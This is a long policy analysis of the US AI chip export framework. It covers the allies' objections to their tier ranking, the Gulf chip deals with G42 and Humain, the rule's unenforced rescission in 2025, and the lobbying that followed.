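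In their Small Wars Journal article, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła blame the Polish reaction on how the United States communicated the rule rather than on a disagreement about defence. They are probably right that Poland did not object to keeping chips from China. But better communication would have helped only if the United States had a good reason for Poland's ranking. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel made a more useful suggestion in CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, written before the Munich Security Conference in February. They wanted the United States to state any genuine security concerns publicly and set standards that Poland and the Baltic states could meet to reach tier one.

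### Protest, promotion and other suppliers

Some governments criticized the ranking itself, at least as it applied to Europe. Kristen Michal, the Estonian prime minister, said that someone in Washington had "decided to divide Europe into two", with some of NATO's biggest contributors on the lower list. The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025) also quotes his foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, who called the decision thoughtless and harmful to the United States as well. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and cited the paragraph of the US regulation that omitted their countries.

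The protesters did not deny that the United States could rank other countries. The Polish industry letter's signatories said they understood why China and Russia had lost access, and they asked for Poland to join "the First Category". Juozas Olekas, deputy speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, promised "every effort" to get his country onto such lists in future.

Allies put most of their practical effort into getting promoted to tier one. PISM advised the capped EU countries to make a joint bid, but several pursued their own. Portugal's government sent its arguments to the American authorities, while its ministries declined to comment in public. In April, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*, the Swiss government confirmed that it had hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to help it gain full access. Swiss newspapers reported that the contract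 also covered lobbying against Trump's 31% tariff on Swiss goods. Switzerland by then faced both American chip quotas and American tariffs, and could not be sure that Washington would treat them separately.

Analysts disagreed about how far Washington would exploit this. Eitel told Davies that Trump might refuse to raise a country's cap unless it met NATO's spending targets or supported peacekeeping in Ukraine. Antonia Hmaidi, of the German research institute Merics, doubted that he could use the chip rules to extract concessions on other matters. She expected him to have trouble persuading security-minded officials to trade away something they had justified as national security, and thought tariffs would be easier to use for that purpose.

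EU governments also moved closer to American export policy. In May they signed a joint declaration on adding AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their own export controls. The Latvian Foreign Ministry (2025) said one aim was to "promote trust between transatlantic partners", and mentioned the planned American restrictions on Nvidia chips. The declaration looks like the kind of alignment the framework's designers wanted, but the framework was at most one reason for it. The ministry traced the effort back to 2022 and also cited the danger of Russia using the technology in Ukraine.

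In Hurd's terms, it is hard to tell whether a government that asks for a higher tier accepts the system or only wants a better position in it. The Polish case has elements of both. Self-interest alone would not explain Poland's anger over a quota it might not have reached for years. Its officials appealed to loyalty, shared wars and equal treatment, which makes sense only if they thought that legitimate American leadership came with obligations to allies, and that the ranking violated them.

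Among countries outside Europe, Israel and Singapore had lost their earlier exemption, and PISM called Israel's exclusion from tier one questionable. India and Malaysia, which planned large data centres, stood to lose more chip supply. India sought access to chips as part of a wider bargain with Washington. In a joint statement on 13 February 2025, Narendra Modi and Trump promised to cooperate on access to AI processors and to reduce regulatory barriers, while keeping the controls needed to protect the technology. The Gulf states also turned to direct deals with Washington.

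Very few governments could threaten to buy elsewhere. Polish industry experts warned that the limits might push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Davies thought this was unlikely in the near future because most buyers would still prefer Nvidia's more powerful chips. Hoos said Europe could in theory restrict ASML's machines, on which American chip companies depend, but he thought that trying this might severely damage or destroy ASML.

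Building European chips would take years. Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, called the controls "very good news" because they might persuade politicians to invest. He also pointed out that researchers who write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, will keep buying Nvidia chips. In the week of the Paris summit, Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence* quoted Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe could not yet be independent of American supplies. At the summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for the gigafactories, which would still need American chips.

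## The Gulf states, from licence delays to direct deals

Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar had needed American licences to buy AI chips since 2023. Middle-tier status therefore took less away from them than from Polish and Portuguese companies, which could buy chips freely until the framework capped their countries. In some respects it improved the Gulf companies' position. The three Gulf states also had large investment funds and plenty of energy, both of which American AI companies wanted.

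### The first licence requirement

The Gulf's difficulties began seven weeks before BIS announced its 2023 rule. On 28 August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had imposed an extra licence requirement on some of its A100 and H100 chips when sold to some Middle East countries. Nvidia did not name the countries (Arab News, *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*, 2023). The Commerce Department replied that the White House had not blocked chip sales to the Middle East (Al-Monitor, 2023).

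The October rule formally favoured approving chip export licences for all six Gulf monarchies (Covington, 2023). But according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, it effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE and halted or delayed flagship projects there. Both accounts could be true, because the rule required licences rather than banning exports outright.

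American officials feared that the chips would reach China, because both countries had close technology ties with Chinese firms. ECFR argues that the Gulf states had often formed those ties because Washington was reluctant to work with them on the most advanced technology. Chinese companies then used the delays to offer AI platforms with few limits on their use. Gulf policymakers still preferred American technology, which gave Washington leverage over them, but the Chinese offer became a little more attractive the longer they waited.

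### What G42 gave up

The company with the most at stake was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. In November 2023, the New York Times reported on G42's links to Huawei and other Chinese companies (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Within weeks, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." Lim also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 was selling its stakes in Chinese companies in return for assured access to American technology.

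In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and the responsible use of AI. The agreement was between G42 and Microsoft, but they consulted the US and UAE governments closely while drafting it.

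Microsoft's announcement did not mention China or Huawei, and press reports differed on what G42 had promised about Chinese equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that G42 would remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure. The Financial Express cites a New York Times report of a broader promise to remove Chinese gear from G42's operations and stop using Huawei telecom equipment. SiliconANGLE also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to reduce its presence in China.

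Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said in June 2024 that Microsoft's investment in G42 was a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft. He wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence. Seven months later, BIS's framework required every validated end user to stop depending on Huawei equipment and Chinese AI chips. G42 had therefore already accepted the framework's most political condition in a confidential contract.

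Whether the United States coerced G42 depends on the starting point for comparison, as Hurd's distinction suggests. G42 was worse off than in early 2023, when it could buy both American chips and Huawei equipment, but the deal was more attractive than waiting indefinitely for licences, and it brought in $1.5 billion.

### What the middle tier offered

Small buyers in the Gulf were better off under the framework than under the 2023 rules, because it exempted small orders and set published quotas. G42 could also seek national validated end user status, which would eventually let it hold 320,000 H100s in the UAE outside the country's quota.

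The Gulf states, however, did not get quite the same terms as Poland. A less powerful class of AI chips still generally needed a licence for destinations in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub.

The quota was far too small for the data centres the Gulf wanted to build. A 1-gigawatt site could hold about 800,000 H100s, or 16 times one country's allocation. American cloud companies could also have built there, but only within the 7% limit. The AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says the framework posed obstacles to the region's AI ambitions.

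Gulf officials appear to have complained much less in public than Polish or Estonian officials. They were already used to negotiating with Washington for chips, and G42 had an American partner, Microsoft, that could object for it. In February 2025 Microsoft publicly asked the Trump administration to remove the quotas on middle-tier countries but keep the security conditions. It named the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the friendly countries that BIS had put in the middle tier. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the change as a cloud company and as a shareholder in G42.

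### The deals of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Trump visited the Gulf that week, and he and his hosts announced a series of AI agreements. The largest was for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, writes that it would be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. G42 is developing the first major part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with several American companies. One of them, Nvidia, is to supply GB300 chips.

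Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The figure was never an official quota. The Commerce Department did not mention it when it approved exports to G42 that November, nor did BIS in its 2026 rule for the UAE. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy puts combined sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia at hundreds of thousands of chips, which is at least consistent with the reported scale.

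If the 500,000 chips were all GB300s, one year's imports would have been about 38 times the allocation that the framework gave the UAE for three years:

500,000 ÷ 13,192 ≈ 38

The reported division of the chips was closer to the framework. American companies would have owned 80% of them, compared with about 85% in the earlier example of two American cloud companies in a middle-tier country. But the number of chips would have been very different. To hold 400,000 GB300s in the UAE and stay under the framework's 7% limit, American companies would have needed the equivalent of about 22 million H100s worldwide.

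The White House also announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Emirati government promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the chips from being diverted. BIS had wanted similar assurances from governments under the framework, but it had not asked other countries to pay for data centres in America.

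Saudi Arabia made its plans through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Trump also visited Qatar, but the campus and the largest chip plans belonged to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The Center on Global Energy Policy called the new approach a gamble that American companies would earn enough competing with Chinese ones in the Gulf to justify a greater risk of leakage. Its analysts did not know whether this approach or Biden's was right. Much depended on the licences, because neither the campus announcement nor the draft agreement authorised any chip shipments.

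### What the United States licensed

The Commerce Department announced licences for G42 and Humain six months later, on 19 November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince. It allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, treats the approvals as part of a wider American policy of "compute diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

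The table compares these approvals with the larger figures in circulation, counting every chip as a GB300.

| Quantity | Chips | Compared with the framework's country allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 13,192 | 1 |
| Approved for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.7 times |
| Approved for Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.7 times |
| Reported G42 share for one year | 100,000 | 7.6 times |
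| Reported UAE total for one year | 500,000 | 38 times |
| Humain's planned Nvidia purchases | 600,000 | 45 times |

Earlier the same day, Humain had announced a plan to buy 600,000 chips, so its approval covered less than 6% of that number. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain during the visit.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says that G42 was set to receive vastly more computing power than the framework would have allowed. That is true of the reported plan but not clearly true of the November approval. The 35,000 GB300s approved in November equal about 133,000 H100s in computing power. Under the framework, a national validated end user could have held 120,000 H100s in one country at the start of 2026 and 170,000 a quarter later. If BIS had approved G42 for that status, G42 could have received about as much computing power by the spring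 of 2026 without a special deal.

The conditions were harder to compare because the Commerce Department's November *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list them. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". Any company could have read the framework's 19 paragraphs of conditions before applying, but a rival data-centre company in Dubai could not tell from the statement how to get the same treatment.

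The UAE's ambassador in Washington presented the approval as part of an exchange. In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), he mentioned Emirati investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. He said the two countries were together setting a "Gold Standard" for securing chips, models and data, and did not describe the security rules as an American demand.

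### What the companies installed

The first approval, for 35,000 chips, could fill roughly a tenth of Stargate UAE, or 2% of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. This estimate is based on a programme that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 109 megawatts. In November 2025, the first phase of Stargate UAE was still under development, according to Al Otaiba.

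Some equipment did reach the Gulf. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 Humain was serving customers from AI systems built with chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. The first phase of the October programme with Nvidia was due to start before the end of 2026, with larger installations from the middle of 2027. Its 27,000 chips are less than 5% of the 600,000 that Humain had planned to buy.

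The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that the Saudi state company is building 50 of the 84 megawatts, about 60%, for an unnamed American customer. Renting out computing power may be a good business for a country with cheap energy, but it leaves less of the 84 megawatts for the kingdom's own researchers and companies.

### War with Iran and a better rank for the UAE

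The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made the UAE a more valuable ally. It also made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres, because Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles and drones. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect companies to be slow to invest in the region while the war continues.

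On 10 July BIS loosened the controls on the UAE by moving it from country group D:4 to A:5, the group of close allies and partners. The UAE was the first Arab country to receive this status, according to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*. BIS explained in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* likewise presents the change as a reward for wartime help.

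BIS also cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE's improved export controls. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner as well. But the United States had granted that status in September 2024, four months before the framework put the UAE in the middle tier, so that status alone can't explain the change.

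Membership in A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE, except when the recipients were on an approved list:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

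G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by the April deadline or apply for a new approval. The American companies have no deadline and can use a broader exemption that also covers items such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres, while G42 and Core42 are exempt only for chips. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has to consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI.

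The approval of the Emirati armed forces was a sharp change from the framework, which had let BIS bar approved data centres from serving any country's military if it considered the risk unacceptable. The Emirati military could now import the chips itself without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to new revenue for American technology companies.

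Leber and colleagues think the United States gave away too much. They write that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to licences for earlier shipments. Those licences also limited remote use of the data centres from China, but the limits lapsed when G42 no longer needed a licence. In return, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Leber and colleagues also note that key figures around Trump have benefited from Emirati connections.

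BIS would answer that the UAE already has a good export-control system and that an American export-control officer works in the country. An officer can look for smuggled chips but is much less likely to notice a Chinese customer renting chips through a cloud service. The critics therefore had the better argument about cloud access in July.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS partly closed this gap on 19 November with its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies worldwide and covers changes of use after a sale. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

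The UAE's approved companies do not appear to be exempt from the November control. BIS had warned in July that approval did not override its controls on particular uses and users, and it put the November control in the same part of the regulations as those controls. G42 can probably keep importing chips freely, but it would need a licence to rent a few hundred of the newest ones to a Chinese company.

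The November rule also formally restored the older licence requirement for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are still in group D:4. This made little practical difference, because BIS had kept enforcing that requirement after withdrawing the framework. Both countries therefore still need a licence for chips that approved UAE buyers can import without one. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.

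The Gulf states may find Congress less willing to allow chip exports. After Jensen Huang's fall as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, lawmakers renewed efforts to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry that Washington will become more reluctant to approve exports. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the existing deals should survive because they rest on agreements between governments.

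### Bargaining power or familiar terms?

One explanation of the Gulf's success is that its money and energy made the ranking impossible to maintain. American companies wanted sites with enough electricity, and the Gulf states could pay for both those sites and data centres in America. Because they could help the United States build its own AI industry, they had more to offer than countries that only wanted to buy chips. This explains why they got large deals while Portugal was still questioning its low ranking.

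Only the UAE moved to A:5, although Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have energy and large investment funds, so capital and energy do not explain the differences within the Gulf. The UAE had helped the United States in the war, and G42 had broken with Huawei more than two years earlier. Emirati officials also reportedly promised that G42 would become a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Leber and colleagues. Capital and energy seem to have got the Gulf states a hearing and some very large announcements, but not an exemption from licensing.

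The other explanation is that the Gulf states accepted much the same terms the framework would have imposed. This fits the evidence well until the summer of 2026. G42 removed Chinese equipment, the Emirati government gave assurances against diversion, and both G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting conditions. Under the reported Emirati deal, American companies would also own most of the chips.

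The July rule fits a security motive less well, because BIS dropped the security conditions on G42's imports but kept a condition on the company's ownership. The November rule restored a limit on Chinese customers, but not the guards, audits and protection of model weights that the framework required. If American officials had mainly wanted secure data centres, they would more likely have kept the audits and let G42 remain Emirati. Their choice fits better with an interest in American ownership and in rewarding a wartime partner.

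CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that the Gulf partnerships could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned" without good oversight and continued American leverage. The Gulf states seem to be keeping other options open. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre for the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. These investments do not replace Nvidia's chips, but they give the investors a stake in technology that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

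The UAE has reason to want such insurance. BIS made the July changes by regulation, without first inviting public comments, and a later administration could reverse them in the same way. G42's approval will lapse in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 has become an American company by then.

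## May 2025: why the framework was withdrawn

On 7 May 2025, eight days before exporters had to comply with the framework, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to drop it. A BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Nvidia's shares closed up more than 3% that day.

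BIS formally announced the rescission on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had avoided the word "tier" when it set up the country groups, but now used it as a criticism. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the framework. BIS promised a regulation to complete the rescission and, later, a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

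### Still the law, but not enforced

BIS "announced" a rescission on its website, but in a PDF dated 12 May it said only that it had "initiated" one. BIS could not repeal a regulation by press release, and the framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and was still legally in effect a year later.

The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that the announcement appeared, in practice, to restore the rules in force before January 2025. If so, its effects differed greatly from buyer to buyer.

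| Buyer of the most powerful chips | Under the framework | After 13 May 2025, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| German company | One-time certificate | No licence or certificate |
| Malaysian or Polish company ordering 10,000 H100s | Licence, counted against the country's quota | No licence |
| Emirati university ordering 1,000 H100s | No licence, under the small-order exemption | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
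| German subsidiary of a Beijing company | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

Most middle-tier buyers gained, but the Emirati university lost its exemption.

The last row caused confusion for a year because BIS had used the framework to move the 2023 control on Chinese-owned companies into a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters could not tell whether it had also suspended the older control. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the control still applied.

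Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can vote it down. The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun the process of rescinding the framework. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, GAO agreed, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete the rescission. But GAO decided that the order not to enforce the framework was a rule, because it was final and applied to everyone, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

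BIS still did not enforce the framework. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their shipments against it because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that sent a large order to Warsaw without a licence in June 2025 might therefore have had only a press release to protect it from a case until June 2030.

### The guidance on China

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. The most far-reaching was BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), on advanced Chinese AI chips. It named three of Huawei's: the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, store or service goods if they know that someone has broken American export law in connection with them. BIS applied it in four steps:

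1. The chip's designer probably used American software, or its manufacturer used equipment based on American technology, so the foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over the chip.
2. The designer and manufacturer therefore probably needed American licences to send each other the design files and the finished chips.
3. Unless they obtained those licences, they probably broke the law.
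4. BIS has now told everyone this, so anyone who uses the chip without checking risks a penalty.

The framework had required companies to stop depending on Chinese AI chips only if they wanted validated end user status. BIS now warned every company in the world that using these chips could be illegal. Penalties could include imprisonment, though BIS promised not to pursue companies that obtained a chip only to test it.

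BIS originally declared that using the Huawei chips "anywhere in the world" would break American law. It soon removed those words from its press release but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). China then threatened legal action against companies that complied. A Malaysian data centre with Huawei chips could now get into trouble with the US for using them or with China for removing them.

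A second document dealt with Chinese AI models. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a customer would use American chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial model would not meet the second condition. But Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advises suppliers to treat any training for a Chinese company as a warning sign and investigate. BIS added that it could blacklist foreign companies for training dangerous models even if the companies had not broken its rules.

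The third document was a checklist for spotting smugglers. Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, counts 11 warning signs in it, such as delivery to a residential address, and seven recommended checks. BIS also encouraged sellers to visit data centres or use independent auditors. The framework had made audits compulsory for validated end users, but now they were only good practice.

The law firm Steptoe concluded that the administration had changed its strategy without broadly retreating from AI export controls.

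### What the companies objected to

Oracle started its public campaign before the Biden administration had issued the rule. On 19 December 2024 its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI to China. In January, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), he complained that officials had not consulted the industry and claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. That figure is hard to believe, since the United States and tier one countries already had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

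Some of Glueck's later criticisms were better. In *America Last* (2025), he points out that Switzerland and Poland were among the 20 favoured countries in a leaked draft but not among the final 18. If so, the Swiss had good reason to ask whether Washington had removed them. He also argues that no data centre abroad could meet FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires a location under American jurisdiction. BIS would have had to waive that control for its scheme to work.

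Glueck's argument about the limits on cloud companies is weaker. The framework let them place up to 25% of their computing power in the middle tier, with no more than 7% in any one country. Glueck divides 25 by 7 and concludes that each American cloud company would serve only three or four middle-tier countries, but a company could have put 1% in each of 25 countries. Oracle had a particular reason to dislike the 7% limit, because its planned investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded it.

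Nvidia complained in January that officials had drafted the rule in secret and were trying to "rig market outcomes". It also objected to controls on technology found in ordinary gaming computers, although BIS had exempted gaming chips outside the third tier. The quotas threatened Nvidia's sales directly. Two trade groups, one for chip companies and one for chip equipment makers, also wrote to Biden to complain, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

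Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and abolish the quotas. In February its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that customers in middle-tier countries no longer trusted that they could buy enough computing power in future. He had just visited Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion. In May he told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent "a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on us" (Value the Markets, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

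Republicans in Congress took up many of the same arguments. In an April letter, seven senators asked for the rule's withdrawal, calling it a "rushed midnight rule" and objecting to where it ranked Israel (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). On 30 April, two House members urged the administration to withdraw or restructure the rule (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025). They compared the danger of losing markets to China with America's earlier loss of leadership in 5G networks.

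The lobbying clearly mattered. Kharon and Morrison Foerster both observe that BIS adopted the industry's criticisms. But the companies had made much the same case to the Biden administration and lost, and they did not always win under Trump. In April his administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge connected with its China sales. BIS also dropped the security standards along with the quotas, although Microsoft had wanted to keep the standards.

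### Protests, deals and faulty design

Foreign governments had also lobbied against the framework. Polish officials had been pressing for a better tier since January, and Axios reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were lobbying hard before Trump's visit to the Gulf. BIS itself cited the diplomatic damage. But BIS could have satisfied Poland, Switzerland and Israel by adding them to the list of favoured countries. The administration was also imposing tariffs on many of the same countries that spring, so it was evidently willing to offend them over other matters.

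A wish to make deals country by country explains more of the withdrawal, though not all of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. At the end of April, Reuters reported that officials were considering replacing the tiers with a worldwide licence requirement and agreements between governments (Taipei Times 2025). One source said this would make chips easier to use as leverage in other negotiations. Another source told The National (2025) that American officials had already described such options to the Emirates.

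In May 2025 BIS returned in practice to the 2023 rules. This kept its leverage over the Gulf, where Trump announced large deals that week, but gave up most of its leverage over Poland, India and Malaysia, though those countries still had reason to worry about the promised replacement. If BIS had wanted the most bargaining power, it would have kept the worldwide licence requirement and abolished the published quotas.

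The Trump administration could have fixed the faults in the framework's design without withdrawing it. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended keeping the tiers but adding more favoured countries, creating a way to move up, raising India's quota and removing the 7% limit. It also recommended a tighter limit on small orders, because a buyer could get round the existing one by setting up several shell organisations. The small-order exemption would have fallen from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then doubled each year for three years to reach 2,400. Trump officials were reportedly considering a limit of 500, and for months they had talked of making the rule "stronger but simpler".

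The most likely explanation is that the administration agreed on what it disliked but not on what should replace it. Carnegie's analysts described competing factions in early May, and the compliance date forced a decision by 15 May. Later events fit this explanation. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its earlier plan for that rule, BIS had intended to rescind only "portions" of the framework. Commercial and diplomatic pressure made it difficult to let the framework take effect, and suspending it required much less agreement than rewriting it.

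### The defenders

*Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted on 29 April by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, strongly supported the rule. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and argued that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. It opposed even a pause while officials revised the rule, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips before the May deadline. It also asked for changes, including a way for countries with good security to move up a tier, a lower limit on small orders and more money for BIS.

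Its evidence of smuggling was uneven. One example involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so they cannot have been the $25,000 processors at issue. A $390 million case in Singapore, involving servers with Nvidia chips, was much more relevant. Singapore had been exempt from the 2023 licence requirement, and the framework would have brought large orders there under review.

Anthropic was also unusually frank about American leverage. It wrote that because chips were scarce and exports were controlled worldwide, other countries could get large amounts of advanced computing only by investing in American AI infrastructure and complying with American controls. It presented this as an advantage of the framework. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it needed chips and limits on foreign buyers could leave more for American developers.

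On 31 July, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to reinstate the framework's provisions that discouraged companies from moving AI infrastructure abroad and guarded against misuse (Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

### Who defeated the framework?

Hurd suggests looking at whether powerful actors help an institution in trouble. The framework's prominent defenders were American companies, analysts and politicians. The European Commission, which represents the ten favoured EU members as well as the other 17, welcomed the withdrawal. This is only modest evidence, because governments seldom campaign for another country's regulations, but it suggests that even top-tier states felt little obligation to uphold the framework.

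The foreign governments' complaints worked mainly because American companies and Republican politicians repeated them. Few of the protesting governments could buy comparable chips elsewhere, and most had asked for promotion to a better tier rather than threatened to leave, so the withdrawal does not mean that foreign resistance defeated the United States. This partly resembles the "penetrated" hegemony that Deudney and Ikenberry describe. But Poland's case was much stronger because Microsoft also made it, and a country where no large American company planned to invest would have had less help.

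American companies did not have a veto over their government's policy, although they own much of the network through which Washington exercises its power and lose sales when it restricts access. With a veto, they could have blocked the framework without waiting for a new president. The technology industry was also divided, with Nvidia and Oracle opposing the framework and Anthropic supporting it.

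The evidence best fits the view that the US government dropped the published rule but kept its power over chip exports. BIS never gave up its claim to jurisdiction over chips made abroad, and it used that claim to threaten users of Huawei's chips everywhere on the day it dropped the framework. It also kept the licences that gave it leverage over the Gulf. For buyers in Malaysia or Portugal, though, the withdrawal actually loosened the controls.

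The withdrawal left buyers without a published statement of the terms. The quotas were crude and the ranking badly explained, but a company could look them up. By July 2026 Smith, who had campaigned against the quotas, was complaining of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Fortune (2026)). He was talking about restrictions on AI models, but a company planning a data centre had a similar problem.

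### Why adapt to a rule that may not last?

The order not to enforce the framework came 120 days after its issue. The Biden administration had asked other countries to make slow and expensive changes, such as rebuilding data centres, replacing Chinese equipment and tightening export controls, in return for access to AI chips that the next president could alter. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is worth little because the party making it can later break it with little penalty.

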